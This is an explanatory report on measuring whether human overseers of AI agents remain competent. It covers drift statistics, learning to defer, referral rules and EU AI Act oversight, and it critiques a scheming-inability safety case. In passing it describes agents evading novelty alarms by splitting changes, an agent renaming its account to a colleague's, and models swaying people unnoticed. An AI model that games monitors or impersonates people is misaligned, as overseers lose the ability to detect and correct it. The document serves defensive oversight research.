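To calculate a novelty score, software turns each code change into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar changes get similar lists. The company could measure the distance from a new change to the tenth most similar past change with a known outcome, and flag the new change if that distance is greater than it was for 95% of past changes. This would flag about 10 of the 200 changes in an ordinary week. A week with 40 flags would suggest that the agents had started doing something different.

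However, a new case isn't always a hard one. The engineer might easily judge ordinary billing rules in an unusual layout, yet overlook a missing permission check in code that looks routine. Her record on similar cases is therefore more informative than novelty alone. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that uses a similar approach. It takes a small set of an expert's past judgments, gives most weight to the cases that resemble the new one, and estimates whether the expert will get the new one right. If the engineer caught only 6 of the 20 most similar flaws, the company should worry even if the change looks familiar.

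### Do independent reviewers agree?

If a question has a correct answer and two reviewers working independently disagree on it, at least one of them is wrong. Some questions have no correct answer, though. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examines AI models that detect sexism in Arabic comments. Three people had labelled each comment, and the models' errors were concentrated on comments where the annotators split two to one. On those comments, the models differed from the majority 30–45% of the time, while a randomly chosen annotator differs from it a third of the time. Much of the apparent error was therefore real disagreement between people, which a designer should handle differently from a reviewer's lack of skill.

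A fall in disagreement can also be a bad sign. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their errors are independent, they both miss 4% of flaws and disagree about 32%. If they have learned the same habits, they might disagree about only 10% but both miss 15%, almost four times as many.

### Speed and approval rates

The company can compare the length of each review with the engineer's usual time for changes of that size. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe a Google DeepMind project in which raters checked facts in AI-written answers. In the first round, they completed about 25 checks an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. In a later round, raters averaged 13 an hour, and those without AI help were right 82.7% of the time. The later raters also had more practice, so slowing down may not explain their higher accuracy.

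Review time doesn't by itself show whether a reviewer's judgment is sound. AISI points to research suggesting that people should decide quickly on very easy cases and also on very hard ones, where extra time would achieve little. The programmers who checked the RLHF-trained model's code spent slightly longer on it and still approved more of its errors.

An approval rate shows a shift in strictness much better than a loss of skill. With 2% of changes flawed, the engineer flags about 13 of 200 changes in an average week, and anywhere from 6 to 20 would be normal. If she lost all ability to tell flawed changes from sound ones, and flagged 5% of both, she would flag about 10. The company would need about two months of data before that drop was clear, and it might then conclude that the agents had improved.

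A rise in false alarms is easier to see. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. If the engineer's false-alarm rate rose by the same 11 points, she would flag about 34 changes a week instead of 13.

### Following test results from week to week

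Suppose one of the engineer's colleagues checks 1,000 card payments a week for fraud. The company can plant 20 fraudulent ones among them without making fraud conspicuously common. He normally misses 10%, or two a week on average. The chance that he misses five or more in a given week, although nothing about him has changed, is:

P(5 or more misses) = 1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) − P(3) − P(4) ≈ 4.3%

This will happen about one week in 23, or roughly twice a year, so one bad week is weak evidence of a decline. But if the company ignores bad weeks, it may overlook a real one. A running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), combines the evidence from several weeks:

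new total = old total + this week's misses − 3, or zero if the result is negative

The 3 is halfway between the two misses the company now expects each week and the four it would expect if his miss rate doubled. Resetting negative totals to zero stops a long run of good weeks from hiding a later decline. Suppose the company investigates when the total reaches 5.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
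|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The five misses in week 2 don't trigger an investigation, and the total falls again the next week. From week 4 he misses slightly too many every week, and in week 7 the total reaches 5. A rule that required six misses in one week would still have given no warning.

Any rule can give faster warnings if the company accepts more false ones, so it should compare both figures.

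| Rule for giving a warning | Average time between false warnings | Average time to notice a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more misses in a week | 23 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| 6 or more misses in a week | 89 weeks | 5.1 weeks |
| 7 or more misses in a week | 419 weeks | 11.5 weeks |
| Running total reaches 5 | About 310 weeks | About 5.2 weeks |

The running total gives a warning about as quickly as the six-miss rule, with less than a third as many false warnings. The seven-miss rule gives slightly fewer false warnings but takes more than twice as long to detect the decline.

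The engineer judges far fewer cases. If the company hides two flaws a week in the work she reviews, it needs ten weeks to collect as much evidence as it gets from her colleague in one. Noticing a similar decline would take about a year. Her test results are therefore mainly useful for detecting slow changes, and the company needs other signals to detect faster ones.

Check items that are too easy can also miss a decline in accuracy. Mou and colleagues looked at people who had labelled simple pictures for a public dataset, and found nine who passed the dataset's official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of their sessions to the second.

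### Letting the overseer decline

Before anyone has collected statistics, the engineer can say that she can't judge a change. The raters in the DeepMind project had a button for this, labelled "Can't confidently assess". But they were told to avoid it if they could, and the analysis counted it as a wrong answer. That scoring makes sense for comparing accuracy, but a company that used it on its overseers would encourage them to guess.

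The company can check whether her statements are informative by also asking for her best guess on the changes she declines to judge. If she is right on 60% of those and 95% of the rest, she knows a good deal about her own limits. If she is right on 95% of both, she is declining too readily.

An overseer's stated doubt is a sign that she may be out of range, but her silence is much weaker evidence that she is in range, because people can be confidently wrong. The freelancers studied by Recchia and colleagues grew more confident in an AI's wrong answers after researching them. AISI lists as an open question whether training would improve if developers gave less weight to judgments that raters were unsure about.

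### Learning to defer

Instead of waiting for a warning, a company can train an AI model to decide which cases a person should judge. This is called learning to defer. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag set out a widely used method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). It trains a classifier, which answers cases itself, together with a rejector, which decides when to pass a case to the expert. The training data contain each case, its correct answer and the expert's answer. The ideal rejector sends case x to the expert when:

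P(expert is right on x) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right on x)

Suppose the company has an AI reviewer that is right on 85% of database changes. The engineer is right on 95%, according to the company's records, so the system sends these changes to her. Then the agents adopt a new database design, and she is right on only 70%. If the AI reviewer is still right on 85%, the system should send the changes to it instead. But the system's estimate of her accuracy comes from the old records, so it keeps sending them to her. She gets 30 of every 100 wrong, when the AI reviewer would get 15 wrong. Tailor and colleagues write that if an expert's behaviour changes after training, "the system will break".

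Mou and colleagues addressed part of this problem by giving the rejector the time and the expert's recent results as inputs. They tested the method on image labelling, using simulated experts whose accuracy varied over time like that of real annotators. For the annotator with the sharpest decline, the combined accuracy of expert and model was 90.4% with ordinary learning to defer and 93.7% with the new method. The gain was similar when they replayed the annotator's real answers instead of simulating them.

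Most of the improvement came from learning when the expert's accuracy usually dropped. Without feedback on the expert's answers, the system still reached 93.3%. Feedback mattered more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but even then it added at most about 0.6 points in the reported tests. The method assumes that the kinds of cases stay the same, so it could help with an engineer who tires every afternoon, but it wasn't designed for agents that start writing a new kind of code.

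The system also gets the expert's results only on cases it sends her. If it classifies her as unreliable and stops sending her cases, it can't detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending some cases anyway to collect feedback. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies systems that keep learning as they work, including when experts drift between perfect accuracy and random answers.

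Many versions of learning to defer still assume stable conditions. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for instance, does not analyse changes in expert behaviour. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) describe practical obstacles in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*. Learning to defer often needs a human answer for every training case, as well as correct answers from a source other than those people. Companies also have to limit how many cases they send to each expert.

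### When the inputs are unfamiliar to the AI

People might do well where an AI system does badly, on cases unlike its training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with three tasks. People predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and what someone's profession was, based on a short biography.

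The researchers trained the AI on only part of each dataset. In the pretrial release task, it learned from defendants aged 25 or over, so younger defendants were unfamiliar to it. In the profession task, it learned from longer biographies, so shorter ones were unfamiliar. Each task had 1,296 participants, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Some worked alone. The others saw AI explanations during training, and some also had AI help during the task.

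| Share correct | People alone, familiar | AI alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar | AI alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with AI help did significantly worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but they never did significantly better than the AI. In the two tasks about defendants, people were less likely to agree with the AI's wrong predictions when the case was unfamiliar. This wasn't true in the task about professions, which people found easier to reason about.

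Interactive explanations, which let people change a defendant's age, for instance, and watch the prediction change, did not make people more accurate. But in both tasks about defendants, people with these explanations were more likely to call the AI's help useful. An overseer's satisfaction with her tools is therefore a poor sign that she is still within her competence.

These cases were unfamiliar to the AI but not necessarily to the participants, who were not judges or other specialists. The AI models were simple by today's standards. The experiment can't show how an expert would do on cases new to both her and the AI, but it is a reason not to assume that people will make up for an AI's weaknesses on unfamiliar cases.

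### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

Jain and colleagues had more success by giving people only the cases on which their AI was unsure. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, repeating this up to 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

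If that share was above 62%, the researchers kept the AI's verdict. Otherwise, they used the majority verdict of several people. This sent 280 sentences, about 15%, to people. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, majority verdict | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Cases divided by the AI's confidence | 89.3% |
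| Same division, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The researchers compared unaided raters with raters who saw the AI's work presented in one of nine ways. Only one presentation significantly improved individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It showed the search results and selected quotations but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. When raters saw both the verdict and the reasoning, they did better than unaided raters if the AI was right but significantly worse if it was wrong. Sophie Bridgers, one of the researchers, warns in a talk called *Scalable Oversight* that an average gain can hide this kind of harm, so a company should check the cases where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong.

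By a later round, the raters had become more skilled, and the evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than when they worked alone. Dividing the cases still helped, and overall accuracy was 90.3%. A company that chose its form of assistance once and never retested it could make its overseers less accurate.

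The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the measured gain is probably slightly too high. The method depends on the AI being unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Low confidence shows that a case may be too hard for the AI, but somebody still has to establish that people can do better.

Xu and colleagues tried a similar division on a much wider range of questions, but it raised accuracy only from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect division would have reached only about 78%. On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. But in one set of these questions, people were better at spotting attempts to manipulate someone, and the AI was better at spotting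 technical threats. Dividing those cases by type of threat might therefore work better than dividing them by confidence, although the researchers didn't test this.

### How often do people and AI do better together?

The DeepMind result is unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed the 106 experiments that Recchia and colleagues mention. On average, people and AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever did better alone.

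The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. It covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A company that ignored the deference baseline would often see only the improvement.

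Combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. This fits the DeepMind experiment, in which each sentence went to either the AI or people. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. We can't generally assume that people and AI make independent errors, so a reliable way of combining them has to learn where each has an advantage. But the pattern in the experiments is only a correlation, and the studies differ in many other ways.

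These averages also measure performance on tasks with known answers. They don't show whether a person would stop a rare, disastrous action that the AI approved, and stopping such actions may be the main reason for keeping an overseer.

### Cases that set off no alarm

Some cases look familiar but are new in substance. When the payments company's bank began acting on duplicate requests, code that resent a request still looked exactly like hundreds of changes the engineer had approved, so a novelty score based on the code alone would have been close to zero. The company could also base the score on the versions of the bank's system, the agents and any outside software. Every change that resends a request would then count as new after the bank's update. This works only for updates that somebody records, and a month with many updates could make nearly everything look new.

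Errors that all overseers share produce no disagreement. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n people or AI models is worth, if γ is the correlation between their votes:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten. These figures describe how steady the group's vote is, not whether it is right. If a case misleads most of the group, adding more members makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

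AI reviewers have this problem too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges compared pairs of AI systems. In up to 28% of comparisons, treating every vote as independent evidence produced a significant winner, but there was no significant winner after the researchers allowed for shared errors.

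Training on approvals can also favour changes that avoid the alarms, just as it favours errors the engineer can't see. If a specialist rejects most of the flawed changes with high novelty scores, flawed designs that resemble familiar code become more common. There are then fewer alarms, and the agents' work seems to have become more conventional. An agent that knew how the score worked could also avoid the alarms deliberately, for example by splitting an unusual change into several ordinary-looking ones.

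The company can make this harder by keeping the alarms' results out of training. It can also have a separate AI system write flawed changes that trigger none of the five signals, then count how many the engineer approves.

Random checks are the most direct protection, because they leave no pattern for an agent to avoid. Suppose specialists thoroughly re-examine ten approvals a week, chosen at random whether or not they set off an alarm. At the engineer's usual rate of 4 flaws in 935 approvals, they would find about two flaws a year. If the rate rose tenfold, they would find about 22. But they would find nothing if they shared her mistake, so some of the checks should test what the code does, for instance by running it against a copy of the bank's current system.

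## Referring, stopping or slowing down at the limit

A warning is useful only if it changes what happens next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using an AI model to label each one. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 31%, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. These runs came from research datasets, so they don't show how a company with human overseers would do. Still, they are a good reason to decide beforehand what happens when a problem is flagged. At the payments company, the safest default is to hold a flagged change until the question is settled by someone competent to judge it or by a test that replaces judgment.

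### Ways to settle the case

| Option | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A better-qualified person | A known error rate on this type of question | Seniority in a neighbouring field passes for competence |
| A panel | Members with different knowledge who answer separately first | Every member lacks the same fact |
| A formal proof or physical test | The right requirement, or realistic test conditions | It settles the wrong question |
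| An AI reviewer | Tests against ground truth on similar cases | Nobody can tell when it is wrong |
| Refusal | An acceptable fallback, such as keeping the old code | Doing nothing also causes harm |
| Delay | New information that will arrive by a known date | The wait ends and nobody knows more |

The obvious choice is to refer the question to a better-qualified person, if one exists. The engineer should ask something specific, such as whether the encryption keys are safe, and leave out her own guess so that it doesn't influence the specialist. The company also needs evidence that the specialist can answer that question better than she can, because even a famous cryptographer may know little about how this bank handles keys.

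**A panel** can help with ambiguous cases, but how well it works depends heavily on its voting rule. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of flaws and wrongly flag 5% of sound changes, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can block a change, they miss only 0.8% of flaws but block about 14% of sound changes. If blocking takes two votes, they miss about 10% of flaws and block 0.7% of sound changes. The company should let one member block a change when a wrong approval would be serious. But if none of the three has heard that the bank now acts on duplicate requests, they will all approve the same flaw under either rule.

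With **a formal proof**, the engineer doesn't have to judge whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, or even understand the argument, because a proof checker applies fixed rules to every step. Somebody still has to judge whether the theorem is the one people need, as with the OpenAI manuscripts whose code proved something other than their main results.

The refund feature that paid customers twice would have had the same problem. If the company had asked for a proof that no two messages to the bank carry the same reference number, the proof would have succeeded, because the refund function attached a new number every time it ran. The bank paid twice because the numbers were different. The right requirement was that the bank pays each refund at most once. Proving that takes a formal description of the bank's behaviour, which can be wrong or out of date.

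With a proof, people still have to get the requirement right, but this is a much smaller job. The requirement may be only a sentence long and apply to hundreds of changes, so the company can justify having several people spend a day on it. A physical test, such as the one with a simulated bank, needs no formal requirement but covers only the conditions somebody thought to include.

**An AI reviewer** brings back the dependency problem. The engineer referred the change because she couldn't judge it, and she may be no better at judging whether to believe an AI reviewer's approval. A rejection can be easier to check. If the reviewer produces a test in which the customer receives two refunds, the engineer can run it herself. An approval comes with no such demonstration, so the company can rely on it only if the reviewer has done well on similar cases with known answers.

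AI reviewers can also be too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, and varied how thoroughly the recommending model claimed to have checked its own work. The reviewers caught more than 99% of errors whether or not they saw a detailed account of these checks, but some rejected more of the correct recommendations when they did. In the most susceptible model, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts became more detailed, while the rates for two Claude Opus models barely changed. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described considerably reduced the false alarms.

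The evidence against every wrong recommendation was visible in that experiment, so it doesn't show how AI reviewers handle hidden errors, which would worry the payments company most. The experiment does show that a company should measure an AI reviewer's false alarms before using it to save experts' time, because a reviewer that rejects nearly everything won't save them any time.

Refusing or delaying approval takes no extra expertise, so both are useful when nobody can judge the case. Waiting makes sense when it will bring better evidence, as when a bank's monthly accounts will show whether a trial refund went out twice. Another month will hardly help anyone judge whether a design will be secure in ten years. Waiting can also be riskier than acting, for example when a change would fix a security hole that criminals are already using.

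### When to refer

Referral takes time and money, so the company needs a rule for when it is worthwhile. The simplest is to refer a case when:

chance of a wrong judgment × cost of a wrong judgment > cost of referral

Suppose a flaw that goes live costs $20,000 on average, and a specialist's review costs $100, including the delay. In the earlier test, 1 in 842 of the engineer's approvals of familiar designs was wrong, compared with 3 in 93 for unfamiliar designs. The expected cost of approving a change is about $24 if the design is familiar and $645 if it is unfamiliar, so she should approve the familiar designs herself and refer the unfamiliar ones. At these costs, referral is worthwhile once the chance of a wrong approval exceeds 0.5%.

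That calculation assumes the specialist is always right. If the specialist catches only two-thirds of the flaws she would miss, referring an unfamiliar change saves $430, and the break-even chance rises to 0.75%. Referring a change to a specialist who is no better than she is at catching its flaws saves nothing, however dangerous the change. In that case the company should test the change, refuse it or wait.

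The cost of a mistake also depends on whether a reviewer blocks or approves a change, and wrongly approving one can cost more. If blocking a good change costs $300, even a 30% chance of blocking wrongly has an expected cost of only $90. A reviewer can therefore reject an unfamiliar change herself when she sees something wrong with it, but she should get help before approving one.

The chance of error is often unknown when a case is out of range. An overseer with no known mistakes on similar cases may have seen very few of them. If the engineer has judged ten such changes, all correctly, her error rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. A cautious company would use that upper limit in the rule, which gives an expected cost of about $5,200. She would need 598 correct judgments in a row to bring the upper limit down to 0.5%.

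The rule works badly for rare disasters because its answer then depends on multiplying two guesses, the probability of the disaster and the harm it would do. For actions such as deleting every customer's payment history, requiring a second approval and a tested backup every time would be better.

### More referrals than experts can handle

Suppose the company's agents now take 10,000 actions a day, and its warning signals flag 3% of them, or 300 cases. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes 100 hours of expert time. The company has four experts who each spend seven hours a day on reviews, so they can review 84 cases a day, leaving 216 unreviewed. Reviewing all 300 would take 15 experts.

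| Response | Agent actions a day | Flagged actions that go ahead unreviewed | Cases waiting after 20 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue the rest | 10,000 | None | 4,320 |
| Raise the threshold for flagging | 10,000 | 216 a day | None |
| Slow all the agents | 2,800 | None | None |
| Slow only the work that causes most flags | 9,100 | None | None |

**Queueing** works for temporary peaks. If the signals normally flag 60 cases a day and then flag 300 on one day, the experts can clear the 216 left over in nine working days. But if 300 arrive every day, the queue keeps growing. After 20 working days, a new case would wait more than ten weeks, and people would soon look for ways around the process.

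**Raising the threshold** eliminates the queue, but the 216 cases that no longer get reviewed are no easier to judge than before. How much harm this does depends on how well the company ranks its cases. Suppose 30 of the 300 flagged actions are really flawed. If the ranking is no better than chance, about 22 flawed actions go ahead unreviewed each day. If the ranking puts 24 of the flawed actions among the top 84, only 6 go ahead. To test the ranking, the experts could use ten of their daily reviews on cases picked at random from below the new threshold. They would find about one flaw a day there if the ranking is no better than chance, and about one every four days if it is the better one.

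**Slowing the agents** keeps every flagged case under review. Slowing all of them equally cuts their output by 72%, but the company can lose much less if the flags are concentrated in one kind of work. Suppose 240 of the 300 flags come from 1,000 database changes a day, and the other 9,000 actions produce 60. Cutting database changes to 100 a day would reduce the flags to 84 while the agents kept 91% of their output. If the database changes all use the same new design, an expert could also spend a week studying that design, though a mistake would then affect every change that relied on the study.

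Without deciding to, the company may also let the experts hurry. To clear all 300 cases, they would have to spend 5.6 minutes on each instead of 20. The records would show no backlog and no unreviewed cases, but the error rates measured at 20 minutes would no longer apply.

When experts are fully booked, each referral delays another case, so they should start with the cases where a minute of their time prevents the most expected harm. A ten-minute case with a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss ($100 of expected loss per minute) should come before a forty-minute case with a 10% chance of a $20,000 loss ($50 per minute).

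### How good does the human review have to be?

All of these calculations depend on how often the person who receives a referral gets it right. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, build this number into a method for deciding whether an organisation can use an AI agent. The agent finishes each case and states its confidence. Cases above a confidence threshold go through automatically, and the rest go to a person. The accuracy of the whole arrangement is then:

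share accepted × agent's accuracy on those cases + share reviewed × people's success rate on those cases

They tried this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half the questions to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test that threshold. To pass, a system and its reviewers had to show with 95% confidence that they were right at least 76% of the time.

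| System | Accuracy alone | Share sent to clinicians | Estimated accuracy with review | Lowest human success rate that would still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Of the nearly equal pair mentioned at the start, GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review than Claude Sonnet 5 because its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, this ability was practically unrelated to accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and no threshold was good enough except one that sent every case to clinicians. GLM-5.2 sent so few cases to clinicians that it would have failed even if the clinicians had made no mistakes.

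However, no clinicians reviewed the cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would succeed 90% of the time, and they state that every result depends on this. An organisation using the method can and should substitute a measured rate. The referred cases are the ones on which the agent was least sure, so they may be harder for people too. Reviewers may also defer to the agent. If the two halves of the questions were about equally hard, Claude Sonnet 5 was right on only about 46% of the cases it would have referred. Clinicians who approved all its answers would fall far below the 67.7% they need.

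The last column of the table is therefore the most useful one for a designer, because it turns "a human will check it" into a requirement that somebody can test with items whose answers are already known. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, as assumed here, sending them every case can't produce 95% accuracy, so a hospital that needs 95% has to improve the review itself.

### Who may stop the agents

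The engineer should be able to hold any single change without a manager's permission, because otherwise she can't refer cases in practice. The company shouldn't count the delay against her. Slowing or pausing all the agents affects many more people, so the company should agree on a trigger in advance. For example, the agents could slow down automatically whenever more than 84 cases are waiting, which is a full day's work for the experts. Somebody who doesn't benefit from the agents' output should decide when the agents may speed up again.

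Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague a question through the company chat. It renamed its account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. A stop button would have ended the wait but not restored the account's name. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the paper's 95 failed runs. In 56 of the 95, the agent failed because of a plan or policy that it would have followed again.

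Payments make this worse, because a restored agent may repeat a payment that has already gone out. The company should therefore decide what a safe stop means for each kind of action. For a refund, it might mean finishing the current payment, recording the bank's reply and not starting another payment.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. The payments company's coding agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an AI system that decided which customers could borrow money probably would.

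Article 14 deals mainly with the system's design. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks and the system's autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it "in a safe state". For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

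The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, also lists duties to monitor the system and to suspend its use when a risk appears.

Neither article sets an acceptable error rate for overseers or requires anyone to measure one. Article 14 does name automation bias, and it requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this as an attempt to de-bias human oversight by law. The experiment with the simulated process plant suggested that awareness alone is a weak remedy. A company could satisfy the wording with a training slide while its overseers still approve nearly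 everything.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. One stated reason is that the technical standards were late. Systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same law also softened a separate duty, so companies must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

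The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying both articles. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guideline on human oversight under Article 14. A designer could use it now, but would be wise to add a measured error rate because the Act does not require one.

Aviation law is much more specific about the person in charge. Under US rules, the pilot in command, who has final authority over the operation of the aircraft, can carry passengers only after making at least three take-offs and three landings in the same class of aircraft in the past 90 days. An overseer under the AI Act could go years without judging a case unaided. However, recent practice at take-offs and landings may not preserve the mental skills that pilots struggled with in the simulator study. A similar rule for the engineer should therefore require recent practice at diagnosing failures.

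Under the Digital Omnibus, EU rulemakers must now take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components.

### A safety case that assumed oversight would work

AI developers sometimes rely on human oversight when they argue that a system is safe. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concluded that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests had not found these abilities in Gemini.

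The claim about stealth depends on human overseers. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) conclude that this baseline is "asserted, not demonstrated". DeepMind's diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found neither in DeepMind's paper. The paper also did not explain who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut the model down.

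The reviewers also doubt that overseeing AI is much like overseeing employees. AI systems work faster than people and produce more than people can read, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions unnoticed 35–56% of the time. If AI systems also help write the software that monitors AI, the oversight depends partly on the systems it is supposed to check.

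Some of the review's other evidence is weaker. It cites accidents in which ordinary controls failed, including a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. But the reviewers defined severe financial harm as a loss of more than $1 billion, so that loss is below their threshold. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, is a better example. The reviewers set out to break the argument, and they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or had published it only as research. DeepMind had also listed several of the weaknesses itself, including the speed of AI systems and the economic pressure to weaken oversight.

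The main charge concerns evidence that DeepMind didn't provide, so it doesn't depend on any of the accidents. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft of the review but doesn't seem to have published a reply.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer should supply evidence of how its reviewers and monitoring software perform against realistic attempts to get past them, and evidence that the layers of oversight don't all fail together. A developer could make this precise by borrowing the idea of a break-even figure from *READY or Not*. It would work out the smallest share of sabotage attempts that its reviewers must catch for the safety argument to hold, then hide staged attempts in the reviewers' ordinary work. If that share were 95%, the reviewers would need to catch all 59 of 59 staged attempts to show that they met it, and even that result would cover only the kinds of sabotage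 that somebody had thought to stage.
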